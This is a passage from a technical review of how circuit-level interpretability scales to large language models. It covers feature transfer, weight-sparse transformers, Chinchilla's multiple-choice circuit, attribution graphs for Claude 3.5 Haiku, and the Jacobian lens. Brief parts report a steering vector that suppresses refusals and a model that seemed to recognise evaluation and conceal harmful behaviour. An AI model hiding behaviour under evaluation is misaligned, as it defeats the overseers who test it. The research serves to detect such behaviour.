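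A more flexible version of DFA replaces W with a small neural network. It raised the average from 0.38 to 0.50 on tasks it was trained on, well above direct attribution, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 on left-out tasks. This suggests that much of DFA's performance comes from training on the target.

DFA's units are also coarse. It could at best rank the 32 FFN blocks in Llama 3.1 8B, while the agreement circuits that Arora and colleagues found in that model consist of about 200 neurons. Circuits made of whole components are also a weak reference. *MIB* measures the distance between a method's faithfulness curve and a perfect 1, so lower is better. On the benchmark's tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, this distance was 0.00 to 0.22 for a method that ranks individual edges and 0.18 to 0.67 for a closely related one that ranks whole components.

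### Mapping features between models

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) mapped internal states, rather than circuits, between models. They ran the same text through a small and a large model from one family, then fitted an affine map (matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) that predicts the large model's residual stream at one layer from the small model's. To test the map, they ran text through the small model's early layers, applied the map to the output, and passed the result through the large model's later layers to get a prediction. The table gives the loss in nats.

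| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

The combined model works, so the two residual streams have a lot in common. But it never does better than the small model alone, and in Pythia and Gemma it does clearly worse.

Chen and colleagues also transferred sparse autoencoders from smaller models to larger ones. An autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B left 21% of the variance in that model's activations unexplained, and 42% after transfer to the 9B model. The unexplained share rose from 11% to 39% in GPT-2 and from 17% to 52% in Pythia. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because the transferred features can span at most as many dimensions as the small model has. The transferred autoencoders were still useful as a starting point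 for further training, and one for Pythia-160M reached high quality with 30–50% less compute than an autoencoder trained from scratch.

Single directions transfer unevenly. Chen and colleagues tried to make Gemma answer in a given language by adding a steering vector to its residual stream. In the 9B model, the model's own German vector worked on 85% of prompts, and the one transferred from the 2B model worked on 83%. For Greek, the figures were 87% and 4%. For French, the model's own vector worked on 9% and the transferred one on 69%, which again reflects a poor reference more than good transfer. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better.

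Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used the same two Gemma sizes. They found that steering vectors mapped from the smaller model to the larger one, including one that suppresses refusals, had much the same effect as vectors made in the larger model. They do not establish how large the difference in size can be before this stops working.

Their more direct evidence for shared features is weak. They tried to predict a matrix of 16,384 autoencoder features in the 2B model from the corresponding matrix in the 9B model, and call the remaining error of about 114 small. If each feature vector has length 1, as is common in such autoencoders, the whole matrix has a norm of 128, so 79% of its squared norm is unexplained. Predicting the matrix from 3,584 columns of unrelated numbers would leave about 78% unexplained. This result is expected if the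 two autoencoders list their features in unrelated orders, so it doesn't show that the features themselves differ.

*VERS* (2026) covers by far the widest range of sizes. It takes a direction from Qwen3-1.7B that makes the model express less doubt and so reason more briefly, and maps it into models of 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. On 400 mathematics questions, the mapped direction shortened these models' output by 32%, 30% and 35%, while random directions mapped the same way lengthened it by 4 to 7%. Accuracy on these questions fell by less than one percentage point, but on harder competition problems it fell by 3 to 6 points. Like DFA, the method used the larger model, both to fit the map and to choose the strength of the intervention.

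Reading the larger models' internal states worked less well than steering them. *VERS* also uses a tool, trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, that describes an internal state in words and then rebuilds the state from the description. The rebuilt states captured 63% of the variance in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only 33% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 39% in the 30-billion-parameter one. The descriptions mostly reflected the text and contained little that was specific to the larger model. Even a direction that transfers well doesn't identify a circuit, because it shows what a change to the residual stream does, not which heads or neurons normally make that change.

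*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compares circuits extracted from Llama-7B and Llama-70B, but doesn't predict the larger model's circuit from the smaller one's. It reports edge overlaps of 0.82 for modular arithmetic and 0.74 for factual questions, after matching the two models' features by how their activity correlates. These values are surprisingly high, given that even repeated extractions from Pythia-1.4B overlapped by only 0.385. The units differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but repeating the extraction within Llama-70B would show how much overlap to expect from the method itself.

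## Models trained to have few connections

Training can impose sparse dependencies if they don't appear in large models on their own. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which as few as 1 in 1,000 weights are nonzero. Some of the resulting circuits are small enough to examine weight by weight. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and the method has not yet worked well beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

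### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on Python code, usually with 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix, by absolute value, and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again because they still computed gradients for all weights. They began with dense matrices and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. They also allowed only about 1 in 4 activations to be nonzero.

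Sparsity this extreme limits a neuron's dependencies, whereas pruning half of its weights leaves almost every upstream component connected. Suppose a model has 2,048 stream dimensions and 8,192 neurons per layer, and each neuron reads from 4 dimensions and writes to 4. On average, 16 neurons per layer then write to each dimension. A neuron in the eighth layer is directly connected to at most about 4 × 16 × 7 = 448 of the 57,344 earlier neurons, or 0.8%. The other 99.2% have no direct connection to it. In ordinary models, Knittel and Pfister needed about 10% of earlier neurons for a good approximation.

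### Pruning the model to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one task, the correct continuation is ".add" if a variable defined earlier holds a set, and "+=" if it holds a string.

For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that does it well. Its nodes are single neurons, single attention channels (entries of a query, key or value) and single reads from or writes to a stream dimension. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. Each node i has a trainable mask value τ, and the pruned model uses

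x̃ᵢ = H(τᵢ)xᵢ + (1 − H(τᵢ))x̄ᵢ

where xᵢ is the node's activation, x̄ᵢ its average over the training text, and H a step function that is 1 for positive τ and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the masks to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node kept. Since a step function is flat almost everywhere and gives no useful gradient, the calculation substitutes the slope of a smooth curve.

The target task loss was 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with the same loss on general Python code. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

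Part of the 16-fold difference comes from counting each nonzero weight between surviving nodes as an edge. If 20 stream reads and 20 neurons survive pruning in a dense model, there are 400 edges between them. The same 40 nodes have 25 edges if 1 in 16 of the weights is nonzero. Having fewer edges makes the sparse circuit easier to read, but it doesn't mean that fewer neurons take part in the task.

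### How the model closes a string

The clearest example is a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

1. The opening mark reaches the model as part of a token, either a bracket with a double quote or a bracket with a single quote. The token's embedding enters the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first feed-forward block read the embedding. One is positive for both kinds of quote and so detects an opening quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
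3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector's signal as its key and the type signal as its value. The last token always supplies a positive query, so the head attends to the opening quote.
4. The head copies the type signal to the last position. A positive signal favours a closing double quote, and a negative one favours a single quote.

As a made-up example, suppose the product of query and key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening quote then receives 94% of the attention. If the type signal is 2 for a double quote and −2 for a single one, the head outputs about 1.9 or −1.9.

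The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which this task uses 9. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that one could trace such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less optimistic about a circuit that counts how deeply Python lists are nested. Its six main channels have 283 edges, and the parts they did not describe have another 1,217.

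The list circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens. This should dilute the signal in a long list and cause the model to treat a nested list as if it were not nested. The unpruned model made this mistake. So did dense models of similar ability, which suggests that the dense models track nesting in a similar way.

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's work, including removing leftover nodes by hand.

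### More width at a fixed number of connections

There are two ways to make a sparse model larger: add nonzero weights, or add width and keep the number of nonzero weights constant.

- **More nonzero weights at the same width** improve the model's predictions but enlarge its circuits.
- **More width with the same number of nonzero weights** improves predictions and shrinks circuits. Gao and colleagues kept the number of layers constant in this comparison.

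Their explanation is that a wider model offers more ways to arrange the same number of connections. If L₀ of a model's N weights are nonzero, recording which ones takes roughly L₀ log N bits. With 10 million nonzero weights, the exact number of bits rises from 47 million to 81 million as N grows from 100 million to 1 billion. The wider model can represent everything the narrower one can, and more. Doubling the width while keeping L₀ fixed doubles the number of neurons, so each has half as many nonzero weights on average.

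The counting argument concerns what a model could represent, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find a good arrangement or that each task's circuit will be small. Training on more text generally made the circuits larger, even though it improved the model's predictions. The result also depends on how one measures interpretability. Gao and colleagues tested whether each node in a circuit could be reduced to two values, on and off, without harming performance on the task. Wider models tended to do better on this test too, but so did models with more nonzero weights, which have larger circuits.

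They report that it remains hard to scale models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Even the smallest GPT-2 has more parameters than that. Adding width would help, but it takes a lot of compute. At a density of 1 in 1,000, a model with 50 million nonzero weights has 50 billion weights in total, and the training method computes gradients for all of them.

### Training cost and bridges to dense models

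Current hardware is also poorly suited to scattered zeros. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the efficiency gap, but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match dense ones. They therefore consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way.

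Researchers have also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' residual streams before each attention and feed-forward block. In each bridge, an encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder converts them back. Training penalises translation errors in both directions. It also penalises hybrids, which begin in one model and finish in the other, when their predictions differ from the dense model's.

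To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. In the sparse model, they set a channel that represents quote type to the value it would have for a single quote. They then translated this change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

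These tests link a channel in the sparse model to a direction in the dense model's stream. They don't show that the dense model computes that direction with the same neurons and connections. Both experiments also used four-layer models and simple tasks. For frontier models, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on only a narrow, important range of text, such as text involving deception or refusals.

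### Whether small circuits are faithful

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple English stories. Drori measured circuit size in nodes rather than edges, which avoids the built-in advantage of sparse weights. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

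However, the pruning method also found circuits for behaviour the model doesn't have. Drori invented a task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, in which the correct words were "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

In another task, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people. Drori pruned it using only sentences in which the two had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the other person's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender. The original model was right 81% of the time on those same-gender sentences, so these circuits did not capture how it normally works.

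Drori replaced deleted activations with zero because this gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, which required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Drori suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful. Because Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, Drori's results are weaker evidence against the circuits they found.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used another test, which does not require choosing a task. They removed one feed-forward weight at a time and had a language model write a rule describing where in the text the removal mattered. To pass, a rule had to work reliably on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied also had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%.

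| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The two story models are the best comparison because they have the same design and training text. Sparse training raised the share of weights with a reliable description about sixfold, but more than 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse story model still had none.

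### Where the limit stands

Later work has not removed the limit on size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, still calls it challenging to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Researchers have made progress mainly by changing what they make sparse or by starting from a trained dense model.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. They trained 35 five-layer models on children's stories, varying the width of the feed-forward blocks and the number of neurons allowed to fire. In their main model, 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer fire on any one token. For 14 of 15 predictions, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95% of the probability that the model assigned to its predicted word. The median circuit had 12 neurons. Each circuit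 explains a single prediction, which is easier than explaining a whole task.

They also found that width could make up for sparsity. With M as the width multiplier, the loss roughly followed

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Reducing K from 64 to 8 therefore requires blocks about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. This resembles the benefit of width that Gao and colleagues found, but the result comes from models that all have the same depth and a 256-dimensional stream.

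In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from trained dense models and approximated a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each column of A, with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They applied this to one matrix in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices only in GPT-2 small. After fine-tuning, that model had a loss of 3.44 with 26.8 million nonzero weights. A model they trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much training text.

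About a third of the weights in the converted model's blocks are nonzero, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues. Replacing one matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model also keeps errors from accumulating across layers. In GPT-2 small, the loss was 3.90 before fine-tuning.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a larger model, OLMo-7B, until the attention heads throughout the model used only 0.44% of the possible links between token positions. This raised its loss from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across the models they tested, circuits needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. But the feed-forward neurons kept their dense weights, so each neuron can still draw on as many inputs as before.

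### Three other routes

Three further methods also aim for simpler computation, but only one restricts which units can ever influence each other.

| Method | What becomes sparse | Largest language model tried | Largest model examined for interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders | connections between learned features | Pythia-70M | Pythia-70M |
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | parts of the weights needed on each token | 67 million parameters | 67 million parameters |
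| Sparsely gated linear neurons | neurons active on each token | 4 billion parameters | four-layer model of children's stories |

Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic has used to study Claude models, replace feed-forward blocks with sparsely active features that can write to several later layers. The sparsely connected version also learns which earlier features each feature may depend on, and this list is the same for all text, so it is the closest of the three to dependency sparsity. In the prototype on Pythia-70M, features with around 100 inputs each often looked interpretable, but many features never activated, and reconstruction errors remained high even with all connections in place. Its memory use grows with the square of both the number of features and the number of layers. The method also takes its attention patterns from the original model without explaining them.

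A model with few connections can still have the wrong ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model with a known algorithm to show that cross-layer transcoders can replace a computation with several steps by a sum of single-step ones, which keeps the output correct but loses the intermediate steps.

Adversarial parameter decomposition deals more directly with this kind of false explanation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Goodfire, splits a model's weight matrices into sums of simple parts that each read one direction and write to one direction. For each token, a second network estimates how necessary each part is, as a number g from 0 to 1. The training procedure multiplies each part by a number between g and 1, choosing the numbers that change the output most. The decomposition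 succeeds if the output still hardly changes.

If two parts add 5 and −5 to the same value, deleting both changes nothing, so an ordinary ablation test could omit them from a circuit. Deleting only one shifts the value by 5, so both count as necessary under the adversarial test. Passing the adversarial test is therefore better evidence of faithfulness than passing one fixed ablation. Neurons can still have many inputs, however, because a single part can read from every stream dimension. Yan and colleagues tried a modified version on single matrices in larger models, but the largest whole language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters.

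Sparsely gated linear neurons are the only one of the three designed to save compute. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced each feed-forward block with a large pool of neurons that have no nonlinearity of their own. For each token, a gating network chooses 8 neurons in each of several parallel channels and adds up their outputs:

output = Σ gᵢ(wᵢ · x)uᵢ

where gᵢ is the weight that the gate gives neuron i, and wᵢ and uᵢ are its input and output vectors. In the largest models, each token uses less than 0.1% of the feed-forward parameters. At equal training compute, models of this kind predicted text competitively with dense and mixture-of-experts models, so sparsity of this type need not carry the cost of weight-sparse training.

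Once the gate has chosen, each block applies an ordinary matrix, which researchers can compare across tokens. In the small model trained on children's stories, the block performed similar operations on "dog" and words for other animals. But the gate uses dense matrices to choose based on the whole residual stream, and each chosen neuron can also read the whole stream. The design therefore reduces how many neurons researchers have to examine on a token, but not how many earlier components could have influenced those neurons.

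## Circuit analysis in Chinchilla and in deployed frontier models

Some behaviours appear only in large models, so researchers can't study them in smaller ones. In Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family of language models, one of these was answering a multiple-choice question by letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used it to test circuit analysis on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* Using methods developed on small models, they found the components that produce the letter, but they could only partly explain what those components represent.

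### Answering by letter in Chinchilla

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from biology to accounting, where random guessing gets 25% right. Accuracy depended on whether Lieberum and colleagues scored the letter or the text of the answer.

| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
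| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had some knowledge of the answers but couldn't match them to letters. A simpler test asked only which option was identical to a given word, and again only the 70-billion-parameter model beat chance. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because they are inherently hard. Studying the smaller Chinchilla models could not have revealed this circuit.

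They began with logit attribution, which measures how much a component directly raises each letter's score. If the final normalisation keeps its recorded value r, the model's scores are a sum, and one component contributes

Δ = W f / r

where f is the component's output vector and W is the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores. They then subtracted the average over the four letters. A head that adds 3 to the score of A and 1 to each of the others has a net effect of 1.5 on A.

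Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, which makes 5,200 heads and FFN blocks. Of these, 32 heads and 13 FFN blocks accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. Lieberum and colleagues checked these 45 components with activation patching, copying their activations from one question into a run on another question with a different answer. The model then gave the first question's letter with most of its usual accuracy.

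The 45 components are 0.9% of the total, but they make up only the last stage of the circuit. Lieberum and colleagues used six topics on which Chinchilla did well. They did not study how it retrieves the facts and, like Tigges and colleagues, counted each FFN block as one component. The smaller models can't do the task, so they have no circuit to compare with Chinchilla's.

The attention patterns showed that heads have different roles. "Correct letter" heads attend from the last token to the label of the right answer and copy that label to the output. Content gatherer heads move information from the text of the right answer to the last token, where the correct letter heads use it to choose a label. Some heads attend to one fixed letter whatever the answer is.

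Single components gave less consistent results. Lieberum and colleagues individually patched the two components with the largest direct effects and found much smaller total effects. They had no satisfying explanation for the difference, but later components may have compensated for the change.

### What the correct letter heads represent

To learn how a head identifies the right label, and not only where it attends, Lieberum and colleagues split each query and key into its average over many questions and a deviation from that average. The match score between a query and a key is then the sum of four terms, and only the product of the two deviations carried much information about the right answer.

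They could compress these deviations to three dimensions without harming the heads' performance. Part of this compression follows from the task, because the deviations of four group averages from their common mean never span more than three dimensions. In one head, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron.

Their guess was that the three dimensions encode "nth item in a list". To test it, they changed the questions:

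- Different separators between the answers, or a missing introductory sentence, made no significant difference.
- With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the compressed heads recovered only a third to half of the performance, measured by loss.
- With the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The heads therefore seem to use both an item's place in the list and the particular letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program describing what a correct letter head does, but they consider its variable names only approximately accurate. They expect the inaccuracies to matter for unusual inputs, such as a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

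### Attribution graphs for Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied circuit analysis to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model released in October 2024. Ameisen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, developed the method.

The method starts by replacing the FFN blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream x at one layer and can write to the FFN outputs of that layer and all later ones:

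a⁽ᵏ⁾ = JumpReLU(E⁽ᵏ⁾ x⁽ᵏ⁾)

ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ = sum over layers k ≤ l of D⁽ᵏ→ˡ⁾ a⁽ᵏ⁾

Here a holds the activations of layer k's features, E and D are trained matrices, and ŷ is the reconstructed output of the FFN block in layer l. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the number and strength of active features.

Ameisen and colleagues first tested the method on an 18-layer research model. When they replaced its FFN blocks with the largest transcoder, the model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. They had left out prompts that the original model got wrong or predicted easily.

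To study a single prompt, they add back the reconstruction errors and hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their recorded values, so the output exactly matches the original. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, active features, possible outputs and error nodes. An error node represents the part of an FFN block's output that the transcoder missed. It influences later nodes but has no inputs, so a researcher can't trace it further back.

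The edge from a source s to a target feature t is

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where w is a virtual weight that also includes routes through the attention heads. A feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges. This is the same kind of sum that Knittel and Pfister truncated for neurons, but with learned features as the units and a single prompt instead of a corpus.

### Pruning the graph

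Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues scale the absolute values of each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence through paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the output "Austin" gets 50% of its input from a "Texas" feature, 30% directly from tokens and 20% from an error node. The "Texas" feature in turn gets 60% from tokens and 40% from an error node. Tokens then account for 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 60% of the influence on the output, and errors for the other 40%.

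The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, or roughly 100 edges per node. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues also kept about 100 connections per neuron for a single task. Neither figure measures how many inputs a unit needs across varied text.

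### How closely the graphs match the model

The replacement score is the share of influence that comes from tokens rather than errors. For a prompt about patent examiners, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Cross-layer features also shorten the paths from token to output. On a capital-city prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 with separate transcoders.

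The shorter paths may leave out real steps, as cross-layer transcoders did with the toy model's known algorithm. In one graph made with separate transcoders, seven features for Copenhagen activated one another in sequence. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer.

A better test of a graph is to change a feature and see whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. Over 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. Ameisen and colleagues also disturbed the 18-layer model and its replacement in the same way. The two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but agreed much less over the following layers.

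When the attention patterns stay fixed, changing a feature is almost certain to affect its direct targets, because the change acts through the same weights that define the graph's edges. Effects on more distant features and the final answer are the informative part of the test.

Lindsey and colleagues ran this kind of test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues later traced the Dallas question using Llama's own neurons. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for a planned rhyme before Haiku wrote the line that ended with it, but only in about half of the poems they examined.

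Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this figure is hard to quantify precisely. It depends on their own judgement and choice of prompts, so it isn't a success rate for Claude's ordinary use. Even in the successful cases, they say, the mechanisms they published cover only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic likewise says in its summary of the two papers that the method reveals only part of what happens when Claude responds.

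### The research model compared with Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders of several sizes for both models. The table shows the largest for each.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Training tokens for the transcoder | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
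| The model's accuracy on two-digit addition | 98.6% | 100% |

Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features as the research model's, trained on five times as much text, and used more features on each token, yet its error was nearly twice as large. This suggests that the effort needed to describe a model grows faster than its size, although two models are too few to establish a trend. The training data also differed, because the research model had no post-training and Haiku's transcoder had to cover Haiku's fine-tuning data too. Larger transcoders reduced the error in both models, so a big enough one might close the gap.

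The two models add in similar ways. Both have features for the last digit of a sum and others for its approximate size, though the research model's are less precise. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path determines that the answer ends in 5 and another that it is around 92, and together they give 95. For addition, the small model was therefore a fair guide to the larger model's general method, but not to its accuracy.

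A larger transcoder can also make features too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. Researchers therefore group related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and makes it harder to check whether a mechanism is the same across prompts.

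### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention patterns stay fixed, an attribution graph can't show why a head attends where it does. For example, Haiku was asked a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features for tokens that follow "(B)", but it didn't show how the model determined that B was right. In Chinchilla, attention heads make this choice, and Lieberum and colleagues explained more of it by studying queries and keys directly.

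Error nodes can hide a computation completely. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled capitals and misspellings, and it refused. But almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace the source of the refusal. Safety audits would often involve unusual inputs like this one.

The graph also leaves out inactive features by default. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain an invented answer, a researcher has to work out why the declining features were inactive. Comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about the fictional Michael Batkin revealed these features, but this method requires knowing which comparison to make.

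### Reading a model's state without tracing a circuit

Anthropic's July 2026 work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model than 3.5 Haiku, mostly takes a different approach. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream h at layer l and position t would affect the final layer at the same and later positions, t′. They average this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

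J⁽ˡ⁾ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Multiplying an activation by J and then by the usual output matrix gives a ranked list of words. For example, while Sonnet 4.5 counted to five with instructions to introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues call the representations that the lens picks out the J-space and compare it to a global workspace, a hub proposed in neuroscience whose contents many brain processes can use. When the J-space was suppressed, models could still write fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The lens works poorly in roughly the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it covers only concepts that fit into one token. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary on the work, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe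 the J-space as confined to a band of intermediate layers.

The method is already useful for safety tests. When a model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated, the readings included words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the corresponding representations could reveal harmful behaviour that the model had concealed. In a model trained to write malicious code, the readings included "secretly" and "trick".

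A sceptical article on Hugging Face, *J-Space* (2026), asks how this differs from earlier claims to have read a model's mind. One difference is that the Jacobian lens replaces all the remaining layers with a single matrix. It shows what an internal state tends to make the model say, but not which heads or neurons produced that state or act on it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the same distinction, placing transcoder graphs under circuit discovery and the lens under intermediate representations.

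Gurnee and colleagues report that the lens's directions interact with the model's weights more broadly than other directions do, both upstream and downstream. If many components write to a shared direction, a neuron that reads from it depends on all of them. Such a workspace would therefore make neuron dependencies less sparse, even if it held only a few concepts at any moment.

### The cost of finding circuits

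Cross-layer transcoders need far more compute than Knittel and Pfister's relevance score, which requires no training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute required for two open models on Nvidia's H100 processors. The parameter counts are calculated from the models' published dimensions.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
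| Transcoder parameters | about 65 billion | about 390 billion |
| H100 hours | 210 | 3,844 |

The compute required rises 18-fold because there are 2.5 times as many features, three times as many tokens, and about 2.4 times as many parameters per feature. Each feature has more parameters because the larger model is wider and deeper. A transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter model would be around 40 times the size of the model. This compute is needed only once per model, though, and Ameisen and colleagues note that code that skips inactive features could reduce it substantially.

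CircuitLasso takes a cheaper route. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, record a model's activations on many inputs and then predict each later unit from earlier ones by linear regression:

minimise ‖Z₂ − AᵀZ₁‖² + λ‖A‖₁

Z₁ and Z₂ hold the activations at an earlier and a later point in the model, and A holds the connections between them. The second term penalizes the summed size of the connections, which pushes weak ones to zero. Unlike attribution methods such as EAP-IG, CircuitLasso needs no backward passes. On 16 artificial circuits and the indirect-object task, it was about as accurate as EAP-IG and much faster.

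However, a regression can reflect correlation rather than influence. If feature P drives both Q and R, then Q helps to predict R even when ablating Q would leave R unchanged. Yin and colleagues accept this limit and aim only to outline the strongest dependencies. They also use "neurons" to mean the outputs of attention and FFN blocks. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, circuits built from these outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits built from FFN activations.

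Yin and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters. With learned features, the number of possible connections grows with the square of the dictionary size. There are 268 million possible connections between two layers with 16,384 features each, and a trillion between two layers with a million features each. CircuitLasso reduces the compute needed to examine a given set of units, but not the number of units in the set.

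### What expert routing, long reasoning and tools add

Knittel and Pfister measured neuron-to-neuron dependencies in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Mistral Large 4, which Mistral AI released in October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active on each token. That is about 700 times as many in total as the largest model they measured, and about 33 times as many per token.

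The gap between the two figures comes from its mixture-of-experts design. For each token, a router scores the experts that make up an FFN block, runs the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs:

output = sum over chosen experts e of gₑ(x) FFNₑ(x)

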